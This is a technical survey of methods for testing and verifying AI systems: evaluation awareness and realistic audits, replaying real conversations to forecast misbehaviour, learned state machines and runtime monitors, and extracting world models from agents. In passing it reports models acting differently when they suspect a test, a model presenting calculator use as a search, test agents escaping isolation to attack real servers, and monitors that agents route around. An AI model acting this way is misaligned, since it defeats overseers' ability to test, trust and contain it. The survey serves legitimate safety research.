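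Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check it for unprompted recognition that the model is being tested. In the Bloom experiments, only Grok 4 and three Claude models regularly wrote that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier Claude models. Written reasoning misses some cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of the network's internal activity found signs of an unstated suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

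### Making the scenes more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and gave the seeds more background detail. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. They also made several targets less likely to take drastic steps on their own. Anthropic thinks this was probably because opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, so some targets overlooked them. This decrease in drastic steps may therefore not mean that the targets were safer.

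Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real standing instructions, tool descriptions and program code to work from. They then showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose wrongly in 50% of pairs. In scenes where the target has to fix a program but cannot pass one of the checks without cheating, the judge chose wrongly in 4.6% of pairs with ordinary Petri audits and 32.8% with audits that used the real material.

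The real material helped much less in a scene where the target learns of its own shutdown and has a chance to prevent it. At first, the audits almost never fooled the judge. Rewriting the seed raised the rate of fooling it to 15%, and adding the real material raised it only to 19.3%. The scene itself looked like a test. The judge also often picked real conversations containing harmful user requests as the test when they were paired with more ordinary ones. Even a faithful copy of a real emergency may therefore look fake, which is a problem for testing rare emergencies. A language model could also mistake a real emergency for a test.

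Developers can also run the target inside its everyday software. Dish, an add-on to Petri from Meridian Labs, gives the target the same standing instructions and tools as in normal use. But when a test environment is connected to real networks, what happens in the test can affect systems outside it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that during an OpenAI hacking test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated, and about 700 of them attacked the real servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

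### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for safety testing only if it changes what the target does. OpenAI states that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The clearest experiment is in *Value Leakage* (2026), where a note about a donation biases language models' answers to a task. When the researchers added a sentence saying the prompt was part of an evaluation, the targets mentioned being tested more often and the bias fell greatly. The added sentence should have made no difference if the targets had already suspected a test, so the original bias probably shows how they behave when they suspect nothing. A test they recognised would have hidden much of that bias.

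Other results are less worrying. When Kissane and colleagues made the coding scenes more realistic, they found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Anthropic wrote that recognition had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5.

These findings are compatible, because *Value Leakage* told the targets that they were in a test, whereas Kissane and colleagues only made a test harder to spot. Even their best scenes fooled the judge in only one pair out of three. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a target might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in, which their experiment could not have detected.

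Recognising a simulation can also make a language model's behaviour look worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in the simulation have no consequences, so a bad act in an obviously artificial scene is weaker evidence than the same act in a plausible one.

### Replaying real conversations

Another approach starts from real conversations, so nobody has to invent a scene. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that ChatGPT users had allowed OpenAI to use and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased language model write the next reply. A judge then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The share of replies with each label is a forecast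 of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release, which OpenAI can later compare with the measured rate.

GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% compared with 5.4%), while it classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests that way.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and measured rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the measured rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91. The rates span a factor of about a hundred, and this wide spread raises the correlation, as it did for robot policies. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would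 be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had led to misbehaviour before. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing test in 7. The second method was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the language model before it. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replay was no better than this assumption. But where rates changed substantially, which is what a developer most needs to know about before release, the replay's forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

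The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a language model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the language model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the measured rate had to come from the replay software. Most of the largest errors came from this software. With a perfect copy of the live software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

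The software that coding agents use is even harder to copy, because they may call hundreds of tools in one session. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses, as a Petri auditor does. But they also gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked this extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

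Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

The same judge labelled the replies before and after release, so any misbehaviour it overlooks is missing from both the forecast and the measured rate. The forecast therefore looks accurate despite the omission, and more data would not fix this. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reading the language model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing in future.

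Replay is also poor at measuring rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, developers still need scenes designed to provoke them, even though a language model is more likely to recognise such scenes as tests. Developers can base some of these scenes on real incidents. OpenAI did this for agents that work for long periods, and found that improving the agents' results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

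## State machines learned from an AI's behaviour

Audits like those in Petri sample only some of the paths a language model can take. If researchers could turn an AI's behaviour into a small state machine, a model checker could search every path through it. The state machine would represent the AI instead of its surroundings. Researchers have built such machines by querying a network, compressing a policy and counting steps in an agent's logs.

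### Angluin's L* algorithm

L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a state machine for a system using only the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the system accepts a given input sequence. The second is whether a candidate machine matches the system, and if it doesn't, the answer includes a sequence on which they differ.

Suppose a network screens an office's payment records. It reads a sequence of the letters c (a manager confirms) and p (someone pays), and accepts it if every payment comes directly after a confirmation. L* first queries the network on very short sequences. The network accepts the empty sequence and c, but rejects p, pc and pp. These results fit a two-state machine that starts in "fine", stays there on c, and moves permanently to "violated" on p.

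The comparison then finds the sequence cp, which the network accepts and the machine rejects. In the machine, the empty sequence and c lead to the same state, although a payment is allowed only after c. L* therefore tests each sequence again with p added to the end.

| Sequence so far | Accepted? | Accepted with p added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | unconfirmed |
| c | yes | yes | confirmed |
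| p | no | no | violated |
| cc | yes | yes | confirmed |
| cp | yes | no | unconfirmed |
| pc | no | no | violated |
| pp | no | no | violated |

The table has three different patterns of answers, so the new machine has three states. The table also gives the machine's steps. For example, cp has the same answers as the empty sequence, so a payment in "confirmed" leads back to "unconfirmed". This machine is correct, and L* needed the network's answers on only 11 sequences.

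### Why the comparison is the weak step

A researcher can find out whether the network accepts a sequence by running the network on it. No single run can show that the network matches the machine on every sequence, so in practice the researcher tries many sequences and looks for one where the two give different results.

Suppose the network wrongly stops checking after twenty confirmations in a row and accepts all later payments. The shortest sequence that reveals this fault has twenty c's and two p's. A tester could try all 4.2 million sequences of up to 21 letters without finding a difference. For any finite set of tests, there could be a fault that only a longer sequence reveals. A finite set would be enough if the tester knew the maximum number of states the system could have, but a network whose memory holds fifty 32-bit numbers could have as many as 2^1600 states.

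Angluin proposed random tests as a substitute, which give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. If the network and machine differ on a share ε or more of sequences, the probability that m random sequences all agree is at most (1 − ε)^m. L* may compare several machines before it stops, and each comparison could wrongly pass. To keep the total probability of a wrong pass below δ, a comparison that follows n earlier ones needs

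m = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + (n + 1) · ln 2)

random sequences. With ε and δ both at 0.0005, the first comparison takes about 16,600 sequences and each later one about 1,400 more than the last.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. If the tester draws 22-letter sequences with c and p equally likely, only one in 4.2 million sequences triggers the fault. The 16,600 tests would have a 99.6% chance of missing it, and the guarantee would still be true, because the network and machine differ on far less than 0.05% of such sequences. But if a broken program in the real office keeps sending confirmations, the fault could occur every day.

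### Black-box checking

The weak comparison matters less when the aim is to find faults. Black-box checking combines L* with a model checker, in a loop that Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, set out:

1. L* proposes a machine.
2. A model checker decides whether the machine has the required property.
3. If it does not, the tester runs the counterexample on the real system. If the system violates the property too, the fault is real and the search ends. Otherwise the machine was wrong about this sequence, and L* uses it to refine the machine.
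4. If the machine has the property, the tester looks for a sequence on which the machine and system differ. L* uses any difference to refine the machine. If the tester finds none, the procedure reports that the system has the property.

A reported fault is certain because the tester has reproduced it, but a reported pass depends on the comparison in step 4. That comparison is slow when each test requires running a physical system or a detailed simulation. Shijubo and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by also checking the learned machine against a stricter property, since the resulting counterexamples often expose errors in the machine. This made the search up to 66% faster on a simulated automatic gearbox.

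### Machines from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, a standard tool for text before today's language models, read a sequence one symbol at a time and store what they have read in a vector of numbers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied L* to these networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. To check the machine that L* proposed, they built a second, rough machine by dividing the possible vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. When the two machines disagreed about a sequence, they ran the network on it. The result either gave L* a counterexample or showed that they had to split a region. They note that the two machines can agree with each other and still differ from the network.

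For networks trained on seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds each. A network trained to recognise balanced brackets was a harder case. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. Successive counterexamples extended the machine learned by L* to deeper nesting, until one was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Random testing for 400 seconds reached only two levels of nesting and did not find the fault.

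Another network recognised simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method showed that the network wrongly accepts "25.net". But the method could not produce a good model of this network. After about three minutes, it had built a state machine with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training examples.

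In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues used black-box checking instead of first trying to learn an accurate machine. They trained 30 networks to imitate random machines and tested a total of 138 properties with three methods.

| Method | Properties with a fault found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of questions to the network |
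|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learn a machine, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Black-box checking | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most faults, but its counterexamples were ten times as long as those from black-box checking, which makes it harder to see what went wrong. The learned machines also helped the researchers generalise from individual faults. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the letters abce followed by an e. The learned machine had a loop on abce, and the network made the same mistake when the researchers repeated those four letters up to 100 times. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 faults.

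The researchers also trained seven networks on records of contact between people, with an average test accuracy of 99%. In each network, a learned machine with only two states was enough to find a real fault. Such a small machine models the network very poorly, but running each counterexample on the network removes the false alarms. A finding that a property holds is again only probably approximately correct, for the sequences that the researchers chose to sample.

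### A compressed model with a measured error

L* suits systems that give fixed yes-or-no answers to sequences built from a small set of symbols. A robot's policy deals with continuous positions and speeds, and the same action can have different results. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) compress a trained policy and its environment into a small discrete model. An encoder network maps each real state to one of a finite set of codes. Training also produces the probabilities of moving between codes and a simplified policy that chooses actions using only the code. This policy can run in both the real environment and the model, which a tool such as Storm can check.

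A developer measures the model's error by running the simplified policy in the real environment. Let L be the total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of the next code, averaged over the states the policy visits. Let D be the average difference, over the same states, between the real and modelled probabilities of failure, where a failure t steps ahead has weight γ^t.

The failure probabilities at a state can differ for two reasons. The model may give the wrong distribution for the next code, which adds at most γ times the total variation. The probabilities may also differ at the next state, which adds γ times the difference there. In the long run, next states have the same distribution as current states, so taking averages gives

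D ≤ γL + γD, and therefore D ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the average error is at most 0.099. This is close to the 0.095 that the delivery robot's bound gave for 100 steps, but that bound required the error to be small at every state. Here the error only needs to be small on average over the states the policy visits, and the developer can estimate that average because the policy already exists.

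The derivation requires the environment to keep returning to the same states, as happens in a task that restarts after each attempt. The encoder also has to give failed states different codes from safe ones. Even then, the bound on D is weak for rare situations because it limits only the average error. A state where the policy spends 1% of its time can have an error 100 times the bound.

Early versions were hard to train because the encoder tended to give every state the same code. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) changed the training to directly reduce the errors that appear in the bound. The new training was up to ten times faster, and the simplified policies could match the original ones and sometimes did better. The paper then uses the models to verify how soon the policies fail. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024)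 extends the approach to a building with many rooms. It measures the error of four policies, one for each direction of travel, and combines them to plan a route.

### Counting an agent's steps

L* is poorly suited to language-model agents because it cannot handle noisy answers, and the agents' replies are often random. Their inputs can also be any text. Researchers therefore fit models to logs of what the agents did.

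*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts when an agent is about to break a safety rule. One rule is that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A developer chooses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. For this rule, they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the agent's logs show how often it moved from one state to another.

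For example, the logs contain 184 steps that start with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen. In 31 of these, the next state has the stove on, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or 16.85%. If the steps are independent, the 95% interval is about 12% to 23%. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the logs does not get a probability of zero. If there are four possible next states, one that never occurred in the 184 steps would get a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%.

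These estimates give a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

The choice of predicates determines which situations the chain can distinguish. Suppose the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen, but in half of the logged cases someone has also asked it to fetch a parcel. The agent leaves the stove unattended for too long in 40% of the cases with this errand and 2% of those without it. If no predicate records errands, the chain gives a risk of 21% in both cases. A monitor that intervenes when the estimated probability of safety is below 0.7 would therefore not intervene when the agent has an errand, although the true probability is 0.6. More logs would make the 21% more precise but would not separate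 the two cases. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues point out that their statistical guarantees do not cover errors caused by poor predicates.

### Halted tasks and false alarms

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Completed tasks |
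|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if safety is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if safety is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if safety is below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if safety is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if safety is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting removed 94% of the unsafe behaviour but also 82% of the completed tasks. Adding a warning to the prompt was a better compromise, since it removed 65% of the unsafe behaviour and only 20% of the completed tasks.

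The researchers measured false alarms in simulated driving, using a conventional driving system instead of a language model. On safe drives, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest advance warning of a collision was 38.66 seconds, but this was at the 0.7 threshold, where safe drives also set off the alarm. At 0.3, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a collision, and the shortest would be too late to help.

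Thirty runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. Estimating the probability of safety to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household chains, under the stronger of two guarantees the researchers consider. The results show that a rough chain can give useful warnings, but they do not certify that the agent is safe.

Evidence from other monitors is limited too. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found that run-time monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety rules on LLM agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short periods. In one of the studies, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

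### Learning the states as well

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, learn the states from logged runs instead of fixing them in advance. A language model sorts an agent's actions and their results into categories, such as "looked for information" and "found something useful". The Alergia algorithm then arranges the runs in a tree and merges points if what follows them is statistically similar. Two moments in the same category remain separate states if different things tend to follow them. In the kitchen example, Alergia could in principle separate the cases with and without an errand, if the logs record the request.

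The researchers tried this on an agent that tests computer security, with 20 runs on each of 12 practice machines and at most 20 turns per run. They condensed two of the learned chains, which had 57 and 41 states, to seven states each so that people could read them. The 57-state chain was learned from at most 400 logged turns, or about seven per state, so many of its transition probabilities must be very uncertain. In another case, every path in the learned chain led to success, but 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

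The chains did contain useful information. When the researchers used them to guide a weaker language model one step at a time, its success rate rose from 1.7% to 38.3%. The guidance also drew on commands from the stronger agent's logs, so the improvement does not show that the chains' probabilities are accurate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to use the chains for formal verification and monitoring but have not yet done so.

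### Checking a language model's text

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so for short texts the probabilities don't have to be estimated from logs. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use the model's probabilities to build a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far. Their tool keeps the most likely next tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum, and sends all other continuations to a single end state. It repeats this until the text is a few tokens longer.

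In one test, the tool started from the prompt "The player won because" and kept up to 15 tokens per step, or fewer if their total probability reached 80%. For Mistral-7B, an older open language model, five steps produced 255,085 states, which took over six hours to build and about seven hours to check. Text leaning towards male terms had a probability of 3.65%, compared with 0.3% for text leaning towards female terms.

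These figures are lower bounds, because the discarded continuations may also contain such terms. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each step, it keeps only 0.8^5, or 33%, after five steps. A result of zero would therefore not show that a language model never produces the text. A positive result, like a counterexample, is more informative because it shows that the model can produce the text. When prompted with the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of continuing with text very close to the original, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

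### After an update

A state machine learned from an AI's behaviour describes the version of the AI that produced that behaviour. ProbGuard builds its chain before deployment and does not revise it while the monitor runs. If a developer then replaces the language model, rewrites its instructions or adds a tool, the chain's counts still describe the old agent. The monitor's warnings create a similar mismatch, because they change what the agent does next and the chain was built from runs without warnings.

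A developer can repeat the logged tasks after an update and compare the counts. If 60 of 184 steps now lead to the stove being on, the rate is 33%, well above the old interval of 12% to 23%. Rare transitions are harder to compare. If the update doubles the probability of a dangerous step from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer will probably see none in 184 steps with either version.

The compressed models have the same problem when a policy continues to learn. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then starts to prefer a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data include no forklifts there. The model's average error was small on the old policy's routes, but that estimate does not apply to the new policy. Delgrange proposes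 updating the error estimates as the robot collects data, and treating the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it.

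## Recovering the world model inside an AI

A learned state machine imitates what an AI does. An AI that has worked in a building for months may also have learned how the building works, including facts its designers never wrote down, such as how often the cleaners prop the fire door open. If inspectors could extract that knowledge, they would have a model of the environment without having to make one. This works only if capable AIs contain such a model and the model is accurate.

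### What a capable agent must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reaches many kinds of multi-step goals nearly as reliably as possible must encode the probabilities of its actions' effects on the environment. The proof includes a procedure for working out these probabilities from the agent's choices, without access to the inside of the network and regardless of how the agent learned.

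The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and always picks the same action given the same history and goal.

A goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained into sequences, and sequences can be joined with "or". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, the goal "eventually be in the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step" has a depth of two.

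The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy succeeds 50% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The condition that every state can be reached from every other rules out permanent accidents. The delivery robot's building fails this condition because the robot never gets out of the stairwell. The proof depends on goals that repeat the same action many times, and such repetition is impossible if one outcome ends all further attempts.

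### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot can push a heavy door, which opens with probability p. An inspector gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- beep, then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times
- flash a light, then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times

The first action commits the robot to one alternative, so the inspector only needs to see whether it beeps or flashes. The robot never has to push the door. If p is 30%, these are the chances of success:

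| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | flash |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | flash |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | flash |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | beep |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | beep |

A perfect agent switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3. The inspector divides 3 by the ten pushes and gets an estimate of 30%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative when that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, which is the case at k = 2 and k = 3. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 20%, 30% or 40%.

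In general, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with m pushes has depth n = 2m + 1, because the first action adds one sub-goal and each push adds two, pushing the door and getting the required result. With p = 0.3 and a failure rate of δ = 0.5, the error in estimating p is at most 20 percentage points for 10 pushes, 6.5 for 100 and 2 for 1,000. Even if the agent's failure rate is 0.9 for goals with 1,000 pushes, the error is at most 4.6 points.

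By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate results needs to know which action is most likely to produce a certain state at the next step, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices imply no bounds on any transition probability.

Rare events are also hard to recover. If the door has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening on each push, it will more likely than not stay shut through as many as 692 pushes. A perfect agent therefore bets on no openings in every goal of up to that many pushes, and the inspector estimates the probability as zero. Detecting that the door can open takes a goal depth of nearly 1,400.

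*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that do not see the full state, provided that δ is below 0.5. The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after its first action an agent can do as well as possible on them by moving at random. The goals also refer to real states, so the agent can reach a goal state without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing can be optimal without knowing its environment.

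### Recovering the model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With 500 training steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was still 0.155 at depth 600, the greatest tested. With 10,000, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and then stayed there, probably because the remaining error was the agents' own.

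The procedure worked well on average, even though all the agents failed completely on some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about these agents. They were planners with an explicit world model, which the procedure could not access, so the experiment tests the procedure but does not show that a network trained without a world model acquires one. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices determine the probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that it does not show that the agent uses these probabilities to plan, and they may not be stored anywhere in a readable form.

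### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so a single failure rate for all goals is unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any imperfect agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead certify single transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.

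For the door, their goals would offer a choice between exactly r openings in n pushes and exactly r + 1. The agent's answers for each r confine p to a range. The transition passes if the true p lies in that range, and the error of the estimate is then at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ),

for δ below 0.5. In one test with n = 100, this limit was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the general bound from the original theorem. The comparison flatters the new method somewhat, because Richens and colleagues also derived a tighter limit for highly competent agents.

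Lu and colleagues then used a 625-cell maze to test whether certified transitions are safe to rely on. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

However, the certification step requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. Inspectors can therefore check whether the AI has learned something they have already measured, but they cannot certify what it has learned about a door that nobody has studied. Lu and colleagues hope to remove this requirement in future work.

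### Two tests of a world model

Other researchers have found networks that perform very well despite having an incoherent model of their environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that continue sequences, such as the turns of a taxi ride or the moves of a game. Earlier research had mostly checked whether the next step was legal, but a program can score highly on that test without any model of its environment. In one variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

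Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests for environments that work like a state machine. One of them, the compression test, checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In the payment screener that L\* learned, for example, the sequences c and cc both lead to the state "confirmed". The network fails the test if it allows even one continuation after one of these sequences but not after the other.

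The sequences c and cp lead to different states because a further payment is allowed only after c. For such pairs, the distinction test finds the shortest continuations that are allowed after one history but not the other. It measures how many of these differences the network reproduces, and how many of the differences it produces are real.

### Taxi rides and Othello

The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes computed with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and one from random drives. The networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

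The researchers tested the effect of detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. They counted a route as valid if it still reached the destination along real streets.

| Training routes | Compression test passed | Distinguishing continuations recognised | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 1% of turns replaced | Valid, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
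| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random drives had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to accurate directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the network's map.

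The researchers compared two networks trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship network passed the compression test 0% of the time, and the synthetic-game network passed 98% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic-game network. Championship players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so training on their games does less to make a network learn the whole board.

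Language models showed a similar gap. GPT-4, from 2023, solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases.

### Planets and chess

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor, and formulas fitted to them gave a different and meaningless law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

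*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing indicated which symbols represented nearby values. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training histories. The network then predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. A network of this kind can therefore learn the law, but here it needed help from people who knew that the next position depends only on the last two.

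Chess networks still make illegal moves when an opponent tries to provoke them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks and found none that always played legally. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the network ranked most likely, in 67% against random legal moves, and in 97% against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal one.

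They also trained probes, simple programs that read the position of the pieces from a network's internal activity. In most of the networks, the position the probe read had no causal effect on the next move. Inspectors who find something resembling a world model inside a network therefore still have to check whether the network uses it.

### How both findings can be true

The theorem covers agents that do well on every goal up to a certain depth. The taxi networks learned only to drive to a destination, and two of them mostly failed even at that after a few detours. The theorem implies that an agent with a badly wrong model of some common transition must fail on some goals, and forced detours are one way to find those failures.

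The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the current state, but a taxi network has to infer its position from the turns so far. The compression test detects errors in this inference, so a network could encode every street correctly and still fail because it infers the wrong position.

Training also affects how coherent a network's world model is. The networks trained on random drives and synthetic games had seen a much wider range of situations and had more coherent models. High scores on ordinary tasks are therefore weak evidence that an AI contains an accurate world model. Inspectors would need to test it on goals and situations it seldom encounters.

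### What inspectors could do with the model

Several proposals for safe AI require an accurate model of the environment, and Richens and colleagues expect AI to become capable faster than people can learn such models. Extraction could solve this problem, because the theorem guarantees that the extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals. Inspectors could then run a proposed plan in the extracted model and look at the consequences, as Hibbard wanted. They could also look for mistakes in the AI's beliefs, because the same procedure recovers an agent's beliefs, even false ones, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to them.

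If the main difficulty in aligning an AI is foreseeing what its actions will lead to, a readable world model would do much to solve it. But a world model predicts the result of each action without showing which action the AI will choose. Two robots could use the same model of a building for different ends, one to deliver parcels and the other to stop people from switching it off.

Richens and colleagues describe planning, inferring goals and recovering world models as three versions of one problem. In planning, a world model and a goal determine a policy. In inferring goals, a policy and a world model give information about the goal. Their theorem covers the third case, in which the policy and the goal determine the world model. To recover the world model this way, an inspector has to state the goal and rely on the AI to pursue it.

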